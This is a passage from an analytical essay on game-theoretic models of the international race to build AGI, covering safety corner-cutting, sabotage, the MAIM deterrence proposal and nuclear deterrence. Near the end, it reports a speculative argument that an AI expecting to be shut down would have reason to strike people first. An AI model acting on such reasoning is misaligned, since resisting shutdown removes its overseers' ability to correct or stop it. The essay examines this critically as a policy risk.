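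With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each then has a one in four chance of success, because it must win the race and its AI must also work. If both took full precautions, each would have a one in two chance. But that outcome isn't stable, because a team facing a fully careful rival gains by being slightly less careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the worse outcome gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others.

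The danger depends heavily on enmity and on what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster from their formulas:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

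A larger µ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Ignorance is always safest, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When everybody knows everything, the strongest team wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 at an enmity of 1, and 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5. A leader far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win, so the pressure to cut corners falls mainly on a leader with a close rival.

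Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should merge, share discoveries or build trust, and that researchers should favour technical approaches where taking risks gains little. But the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and then race, and can't put off deployment until they understand the technology better.

### Laggards who gamble

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, working on the American atomic bomb, calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. His calculation was wrong, but some worry lasted until the first test in July 1945. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) use the episode to ask when a government will take such a risk, and cite fear of a German bomb as part of the reason the Americans did. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so this fear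 can explain why the Americans started the project but hardly why they carried out the test.

In the model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can wait or deploy in every round. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that knows more can get the same power with less risk of disaster, and one that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it with no such risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where the enmity *e* is always less than 1.

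According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind usually waits to deploy its AI if it is only moderately hostile or too weak to have much hope of winning. It starts to take risks if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. The reverse is true of a very hostile and fairly capable laggard, which deploys the AI it has because it prefers a gamble to nearly certain defeat, and would be more careful if it drew level. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

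Making the technology safer can also make a disaster more likely. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Neither state uses the most powerful version available to it if each use carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, but both always do if the risk is below about 17 per cent. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster. Reducing enmity never increases the danger in this model.

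Stafford and colleagues found that, at some intermediate levels of risk, each state holds back only if it expects the other to. This is an assurance game, and the states could end up in a much more dangerous race if they misjudge each other.

It might help the rivals to know how far the other has got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that states compete less when they discover a wide gap in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover a narrow one. Overall, sharing this information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, except in very decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. The highest score always wins in the race Armstrong and colleagues imagined, which may be why knowledge looks more harmful there.

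Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness affects safety more than the winner's does. In a summary of their work, they explain that openness also stops a state from wrongly believing that it is behind and starting a dangerous race to catch up.

### When accelerating is a dominant strategy

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each decide whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. The first to build it gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

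A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, accelerating is a dominant strategy and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. One country's payoffs then depend on *c* as follows:

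| The country | Its rival | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 66 | 46 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, the country does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so it is "forced" in the strict sense. When *c* is 30, it does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. Let *q* be the chance that the rival accelerates. Holding back is worth 60(1 − *q*) + 14*q*, and accelerating is worth 46(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, so accelerating is better only if *q* is above 0.47. A government in this position that says it has no choice is assuming that *q* is that high.

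The forecast matters less as the prize gets bigger. If *A* rises from 100 to 180, the gain from accelerating alone becomes 32, which is more than 30, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Officials who persuade their government that AGI will bring a decisive advantage can therefore turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if they are wrong. Sharing has the opposite effect. With *c* at 10, raising the second country's payoff from 20 to 60 cuts the gain to 8 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

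Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way, but acknowledge that this may be false. Suppose one government rates the danger at 10 and the other at 30. The first accelerates whatever the second does. The second would have preferred mutual restraint, but if it knows what the first believes, it accelerates too. Convincing only one government of the danger isn't enough to prevent a race, just as one peaceful government wasn't enough in the earlier models.

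The models also assume that a country gains by hurrying. A country that hurried might have a minor accident that turned its public against AI, or build AGI first and find that its rival could copy the work cheaply. Either would reduce the gain from hurrying and might turn it into a loss.

### A race that lasts for years

AGI may take many rounds of investment, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly whether to accelerate, until one succeeds. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can make restraint stable even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

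In the case with *c* at 10, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and profits made along the way are left out, keeping to the agreement is worth 60. A country that breaks it expects 66 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 50 if it doesn't, because both countries accelerate from then on. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 50 = 51.6, so both countries keep it. If the chance of AGI arriving in a round is above 62.5 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth more than keeping it. An agreement that works for years could therefore fail shortly before AGI arrives, when the countries need it most. Chupilkin's language models attacked for much the same reason when the last round was known in advance.

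Profits from half-finished systems can strengthen or weaken the agreement. A country has another reason to cheat if accelerating alone earns it much more than careful development would, and another reason not to if careful development earns both countries more than a race would. The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues regard verification as essential.

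### Tan's "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) needs only two payoffs to argue for a much bleaker conclusion, that even an enormous shared danger won't slow a race to AGI once it is under way.

Suppose AGI is worth *V*, deploying it costs *I*, and it turns out safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, each country loses *D*. The country that deploys first is the leader, and its rival gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are:

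- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A country prefers leading to following when the payoff from leading is larger. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels when they are compared, and the severity of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The remaining terms set the threshold for racing, and the country deploys if *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

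Deployment has a positive payoff for the leader only if *V* is greater than a second threshold, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Between the two thresholds is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0, and let *I* be 10, π be 0.5 and *D* be 1,000. The threshold for racing is 10/0.5 = 20, and the threshold for a positive payoff is (10 + 500)/0.5 = 1,020. If AGI is worth 100, the leader's payoff is 50 − 500 − 10 = −460 and the follower's is −500. Both lose heavily, but the leader loses slightly less. A larger *D* widens the region between the two thresholds because it raises only the upper one.

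The algebra for the two thresholds is correct, but Tan makes a strong assumption by treating the follower's payoff as the result of waiting. A country gets that payoff if its rival immediately deploys a system that is just as likely to fail. In the example, if neither country deployed, each would get 0, which is far better than −460. The suicide region is therefore an assurance game, in which deploying is the better choice only for a country that expects its rival to deploy.

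Tan compares the paper with the one by Abraham and colleagues and writes that "the opponent's acceleration is the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Tan also contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where waiting means survival and a costlier war makes a first strike less attractive. The formula for the nuclear case is the same as the upper threshold when the winner takes everything, and only the assumption about waiting differs. If a nuclear power were certain that its rival was about to launch, and that it would suffer equally whoever fired first, the cost of war would cancel out there too.

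### What happens if the rival might wait

The assumption is easy to relax. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys at once if a country waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. Waiting then costs *r*(1 − π)*D* on average, and the threshold for racing becomes (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan doesn't make this calculation. With the same illustrative numbers, it gives:

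| Chance that the rival deploys at once | Threshold if *D* = 1,000 | Threshold if *D* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,020 | 10,020 |
| 0.5 | 520 | 5,020 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 1,020 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 120 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

The severity of a catastrophe affects the threshold in every row except the last. If the rival has an even chance of waiting, a country should deploy only if AGI is worth more than 520, which is 26 times Tan's threshold. Even when the rival is 99 per cent likely to deploy, making the catastrophe ten times as bad raises the threshold from 30 to 120.

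A rival that is certain to deploy may still take its time. Suppose it tests its system long enough to raise the chance of safety from 0.5 to 0.9. The country that waits then expects to lose 100 instead of 500, and the threshold for deploying first is 820. Losing the race to a careful rival is much less bad than losing to a reckless one, and a country that deploys early gives up the chance of that smaller loss.

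The RAND model has a milder version of the same feature. Its cost *c* falls on both countries in full as soon as either accelerates. If the rival is certain to accelerate, a country gets 60 − *c* by accelerating and 44 − *c* by holding back, so *c* doesn't affect its choice. In general, the country accelerates when 16 is greater than *c* multiplied by the chance that the rival holds back, because its own restraint prevents the cost only if the rival also holds back.

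Abraham and colleagues point out that two reckless programmes might be more dangerous than one. Suppose the harm is 30 if one country accelerates and 50 if both do. If its rival accelerates, a country then gets 10 by accelerating too and 14 by holding back. Holding back is also better if the rival holds back, so it is now the dominant strategy. The argument that restraint is useless against a racing rival therefore depends on the second racer adding little danger.

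Tan's strongest reply is that the countries can't wait forever. Both keep learning, neither can see exactly how far the other has progressed, and sooner or later one of them will be ready. A government with very good evidence that its rival will deploy tomorrow is close to the situation in the bottom row of the table, but a government that has only heard that "a race is on" doesn't have such evidence.

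### Changing the payoffs

Tan assumes the rival will deploy, so the proposed remedies mostly change the payoffs. One is for the winner to share AGI's value with the follower. In the example, deployment benefits the two countries combined only if AGI is worth more than 2,020. To raise the threshold for racing to that level, the winner would have to give the follower about 49.5 per cent of the value, almost an equal split. A treaty could set the share in advance, but this raises the commitment problem again, because the winner would have to keep its promise once it had the power to break it.

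Another remedy is to make the leader post a bond before it deploys, to be forfeited if no independent body has certified the system as safe. To have its full effect, the bond would have to be twice *D*, or 2,000 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller bond still helps, since one of 200 raises the threshold from 20 to 220.

Tan also considers inspections. If they show a country that its rival is a long way from being able to deploy, the country has time to be careful, even inside the suicide region. But they might also show that the rival is nearly ready, and the country might then rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore wants inspections combined with a shared prize.

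On the same reasoning, Tan expects little from a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident that frightens governments, because it would raise their estimate of *D*, which cancels. This holds only if the accident leaves each government as sure as before that the other will deploy. If the accident visibly shook both governments, each might think the other more likely to wait, and both that belief and the higher estimate of *D* would raise the threshold.

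### A country that thinks it is safer

The model so far assumes that both countries are equally likely to build a safe system. Tan also considers a country that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. The risk of catastrophe then no longer cancels out when the country compares leading with trailing, because it thinks a catastrophe is less likely if it deploys first. This adds *D*(π_self − π_rival) to the advantage of leading. Tan calls this addition the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in statements by the heads of several AI companies.

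The premium can be very large. With *I* still at 10 and *D* at 1,000, a country that gives itself a 50 per cent chance of building a safe system and its rival 49 per cent has a premium of 10. This cancels the whole cost of deployment and lowers the threshold to 0. If the country gives its rival only 40 per cent, the premium rises to 100 and the threshold falls to −180. It would then deploy an AGI it thought worthless, with an even chance of catastrophe, to keep its rival from deploying one.

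Fear of catastrophe now speeds up the race, because the premium grows with *D*. The people most worried about AGI have the strongest reason to build it first, if they think they are the more careful side. Two rivals can easily both think so, though at most one can be right. The effect reverses if the country thinks its rival is more careful. If it gave the rival a 60 per cent chance of success, its threshold would be 220, and it would let the rival go first unless AGI were worth more than that.

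The saviour's argument also depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the country thinks its rival has a 40 per cent chance of building a safe system but only a 50 per cent chance of deploying at once, its own threshold is 420 instead of −180. So a government that wants to race for safety needs to show both that its rival is less careful and that its rival will deploy soon.

### Four possible worlds

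Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model nearly the same situation for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. They conclude that two selfish countries might both choose to pause. In their model, one country may be ahead. Each country either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe does *C* in harm, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

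Modeling the race between two countries gives four "worlds". In "preemption", both countries race. In "trust", an assurance game, each pauses only if it expects the other to. In "safe harmony", both pause. In "subversion", the country in front pauses and the one behind races, hoping to overtake it.

Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe has to seem before two equally advanced countries will pause. The number σ measures how uncertain the result of the race is:

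| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, racing is a dominant strategy if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, the countries are in the world of trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because a country that cuts corners is less sure of winning.

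A large lead changes the pattern. Suppose one country would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with σ at 0.1 and the winner taking everything. If *C* is below about 1.4, both race. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard gambles, much like the hostile laggards that Stafford and colleagues describe. Above 3.6, both pause.

Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues largely because they mean different things by waiting. In Tan's model, a country that waits has lost. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it continues more carefully and may still win. With σ at 0.1, a pausing country has an 18 per cent chance of beating an equally advanced rival that races, and in those cases its caution prevents a catastrophe, so the severity of a catastrophe still affects its decision when the rival races. As σ approaches 0, this chance disappears and no catastrophe is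 bad enough to make a country pause alone, which is Tan's result. Even then, two equal countries can sustain a mutual pause if *C* is above about 2.3.

The pause modelled by Roussel and colleagues is probably more effective than a real one would be, because it removes all risk from the system that eventually wins. Nobody knows whether extra time would do that. The 15 per cent risk they assign to racing is their own estimate, drawn from surveys of AI researchers, and the same figure determines how much speed a country gains in the model by cutting corners. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence in October 2025.

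Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see uncontrolled AI as more dangerous, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates. A government also can't easily prove what value of *C* it has in mind, although its rival needs to know that value before it can safely pause.

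### Adding sabotage

None of these models lets a country damage its rival's programme, an option that the governments in the nuclear cases considered carefully. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes it. The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each sabotages the other.

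Root then adds powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the chance of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play conflicts with the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which repetition can help the countries cooperate. Root finds a possible reason for both countries to cooperate only after including shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to others.

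Sabotage also weakens Tan's argument for deploying first. A country that can delay its rival's system doesn't have to choose between releasing an unsafe system of its own and letting the rival win. But it has to attack to avoid that choice, and the rival may retaliate.

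## Proposals and fears of attacks on a rival's AI projects

A country that fears losing the race to AGI could try to slow its rival down instead of speeding up. It might secretly damage the rival's software or, at the extreme, fire missiles at the data centres where the rival trains its models. Such an attack would be preventive, meant to keep the rival from becoming stronger later. Some strategists expect governments to attack if one country comes close to a decisive advantage, and a few think an open threat to do so would keep the peace. Others think nuclear-armed governments have little reason to attack, and worry more about leaders who believe they are in a desperate race.

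### Why a government might attack

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that an AI race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed to stop them. Mueller was also lead author on RAND's 2006 study of first strikes.

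The motive for such an attack comes from what AGI's advocates say it will do. Its owner might gain weapons that nobody could defend against, a shield against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, or the means to manipulate other countries' politics. A government that believed even part of this might think it would lose its independence if it lost the race. The commitment problem makes this fear worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls preventive war especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others.

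Whether leaders act on the motive depends on what they think an attack would achieve and what it might cost. Let *d* be the chance that the rival, left alone, will build AGI and use it to dominate, and let *D* be how bad that would be. Let *s* be the chance that an attack prevents this, and *w* the chance that it starts a major war, which would cost *L*. An attack reduces the expected loss from domination by *sdD* and adds an expected loss of *wL*, so it is the better choice when *sdD* is larger than *wL*. These invented numbers treat war and domination as equally bad, except in the last row:

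| | Chance the attack stops the rival | Chance it starts a major war | Attacking is better if the chance of domination exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Covert sabotage of a well-protected project | 3% | 2% | 67% |
| Missile strikes | 40% | 50% | Never better |
| Missile strikes, if domination is twice as bad as war | 40% | 50% | 63% |

A government that is only moderately afraid of a rival's AI projects can be tempted to sabotage them, because sabotage carries little risk. Missile strikes on a nuclear-armed country make sense only to a leader who is fairly sure of being dominated otherwise and would rather risk a war than accept that.

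In another RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

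The second finding reverses the usual picture, in which a desperate laggard attacks the leader. The arithmetic above may explain why. A laggard has to act on a forecast about a machine that nobody has built, against a rival whose existing weapons certainly work. A country that already has AGI knows what the AGI can do, and might be able to use it to make an attack more likely to succeed and harder to answer. The United States was in a comparable position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It did not attack, though it also had too few bombs to be confident of winning.

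Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the RAND work in his newsletter, Import AI (2025). He wrote that the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI." Clark saw a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials need to know what advanced AI might do, but the more seriously they take it, the more reason they may see to attack. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, since they might then be surprised by the technology in the middle of a crisis.

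### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for using this danger comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, quotes the main passages in a critical essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

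Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens other countries whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while a rival that kept control might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Other countries will therefore act before they know the outcome, first by covertly sabotaging the training of the rival's models and, if that fails, perhaps by physically destroying the equipment. Since every government can foresee this, none will dare to openly bid for dominance.

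The idea is attractive because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. In the race models, a country often gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. If the rival can reliably wreck a project that gets too far ahead, that gain disappears. Hendrycks and his co-authors combine the threat with policies to keep advanced chips away from dangerous groups and to stay competitive in AI.

Mazarr objects that MAIM gets nuclear deterrence backwards. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Under MAIM, both sides must always be ready to launch one, and a country can be attacked for making progress in a laboratory.

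It is also hard to say when a country should attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr were early critics of MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr's essay restates their case. They argued that there is no obvious point at which AI research becomes an attempt to dominate the world, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. They expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

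Suppose, for illustration, that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive advantage. An intelligence service detects this 90 per cent of the time, but it also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. An alarm would then be right with probability 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 16 per cent, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six. In 1964 American analysts mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a reactor, and a nuclear plant is much easier to recognise than a breakthrough in software.

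Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that countries will attack anyway, because "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If so, it is better for everybody to know in advance. But this is a prediction about governments, and the historical record is mixed. The United States tolerated the Soviet and Chinese bombs, though some of its officials had called each intolerable. Israel, however, attacked Iraq and Iran, neither of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

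Rehman and colleagues also doubt that either country could carry out the threat, because they think neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger against bombing than against sabotage, since a saboteur might only need to disrupt the leading project. But a project that loses a few months can recover and move somewhere better protected, as Iraq's nuclear programme did after 1981. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

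Even a credible threat of attack might speed up the race. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could presumably prevent the attack, so it would have a reason to hide its best work and move faster, which is the opposite of what MAIM is meant to achieve.

Mueller also argues that the threat of punishment may not deter sabotage. The victim could retaliate by damaging the attacker's own AI projects, but a country that is losing the race might welcome the exchange, because its projects are worth less than the ones it damaged. The victim would then have to threaten something worse, and the attacker might not believe that the victim would start a larger conflict over a spoiled training run. Drawing a clear red line would make the threat more credible, but the attacker would also learn how far it could safely go.

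A country also cannot retaliate without knowing who attacked it. A missile attack on American data centres could hardly be anonymous, but covert sabotage might be. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide probably do less damage. Secrecy is also a problem for MAIM because a country that never learns it was sabotaged has no reason to become more cautious, just as the secret German plan for Liège did nothing to restrain Russia in 1914. And if both countries expect sabotage, either may mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack.

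To address some of these problems, the United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable, a proposal Mueller attributes to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. China would then know that it could stop an American bid for dominance, and would have less reason to attack early. Schelling similarly argued that a country could gain by giving up its ability to surprise. But American AI development is spread over several large private companies, and Mueller doubts that making all of it vulnerable enough would be physically or politically simple. The infrastructure would also be vulnerable to an attacker who had misread the evidence.

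### Whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage

Everything so far assumes that the winner of the race might be able to dominate everyone else. James Fearon, whose model of preventive war explains why a declining state might attack, thinks such dominance is unlikely if the others have nuclear weapons.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons matter because a country can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet it is fairly safe from invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the result. A country that AGI made ten times richer still couldn't safely invade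 a nuclear-armed rival.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the owner of AGI would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces in one attack or stop nearly every weapon the rival launched. Destroying them would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse, so even a very intelligent machine could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could make the attack harder by adding decoys or moving its forces at random, since no intelligence can predict random movements from information it doesn't have. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder, and the rival could find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

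If Fearon is right, most of the case for a preventive attack fails, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities doesn't need to fear conquest. The attack would also be most dangerous when it was supposed to be necessary. A government that bombed a nuclear-armed rival's AGI project would risk nuclear war now to avoid a future in which its own nuclear weapons might no longer protect it.

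Fearon accepts that AGI could bring some military advantages. It might help a country seize territory that its opponent values less than survival, and he mentions that better targeting could help China attack Taiwan. It might also make a nuclear first strike look a little more likely to succeed, which would increase each side's fear of the other in a crisis. He expects the larger danger to come from individuals and small groups who use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons.

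Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They add that asking whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas discussing how humans might defeat them.

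This is a reasonable warning against certainty, but it doesn't support racing. Fearon had already considered an AGI that could do anything the laws of physics allow. If we expected one, he wrote, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, at once. Trying to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The case for winning a race depends on an AGI strong enough to overcome nuclear deterrence but still obedient to its owner.

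Mazarr doubts the decisive advantage for a different reason. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. A discovery made by AI would still need testing, and a factory would have to make the resulting weapon. If so, there will be no single moment when a rival must act or submit. He concedes this could change if a sharp threshold appeared. Rendall and colleagues consider one possible threshold, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival could see one happening.

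### What leaders believe, and how fast things move

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, a war could still start, because governments act on what they expect. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress and the consequences of reaching AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual pace and consequences. European governments in 1914 acted on an exaggerated belief in the power of attack. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons would soon be useless would feel the same pressure as one that was right.

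Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to the 2025 collection, disagree about what would make such a mistake more likely. Kreps blames the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. She expects it to last 15 to 30 years, with governments suspecting each other of progress they can't measure. Nobody can count capabilities hidden in data and code the way satellites count missiles. She compares this period to the years between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly came close to war because each was unsure what the other would do.

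Kreps therefore thinks a faster, more open race could be safer than a slow, secret one. She also hopes AGI would help by using simulations to show leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade or a new weapon. Two governments that used similar simulations might at least agree on what was likely to happen.

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable task that can be done on a computer, and he thinks this speed is the problem. The superpowers had years to work out ways of managing nuclear weapons, and they created a hotline only after the Cuban crisis had frightened them. With AI, the balance could shift within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, though it would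 be preventive unless the rival was about to attack. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene.

Kreps's argument depends on openness. She partly assumes that governments will be able to see how well their rivals' systems perform and how much computing power they use. She admits that a country that reveals more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage, so each has a reason to keep secrets. A race would strengthen that reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness can also do harm when it shows that the rivals are close. Fast development without openness would combine the dangers that worry Kreps with those that worry Brundage.

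### A race that may defeat its own purpose

The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but conclude that the United States should not race, because the same assumptions give a rival an equally strong reason to stop it before it finishes. Racing therefore increases the risk of the great-power war that it is supposed to make winnable. They add that racing also increases the risk of losing control of the superintelligence, and that winning could undermine liberal democracy.

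The argument works well against anyone who thinks the race is about national survival but expects China to accept losing it. Rendall and colleagues find this problem in the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe. He seemed to assume that China would not launch a preventive war to stop the United States. He also assumed that an American government with a lead would choose to use it for safety.

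But a government that puts survival first also has a strong reason not to bomb a nuclear power, so the same two assumptions don't make war certain. The United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba, as Rendall and colleagues recall, but Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike. A country in China's position might likewise look for an option between accepting defeat and attacking.

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk", in which a country that races may lose, provoke a war, or help to create an AI that nobody controls. They regard the last as potentially the worst, and they quote *Superintelligence Strategy* on how officials could come to accept it. Like the people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, a government might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. In Armstrong and colleagues'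 terms, such a government's enmity would be close to 1.

Rendall and colleagues argue that people and an AI could also have reasons to strike each other first. People who suspected an AI of working against them could stop it only before it became too capable. An AI that anticipated this would have a reason to act before they shut it down. Both might strike even if both would rather cooperate, like the armed householder and the burglar. The argument is speculative because no such AI exists, but if it is right, a country could win the race against its human rival and immediately face another opponent with a reason to strike first.

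Supporters of racing can still argue that restraint is useless if the rival races anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's own behaviour affects what its rival does. The important question is then what China is trying to do.

### Whether China is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI faster than anyone else. Many Americans say their country should race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan.

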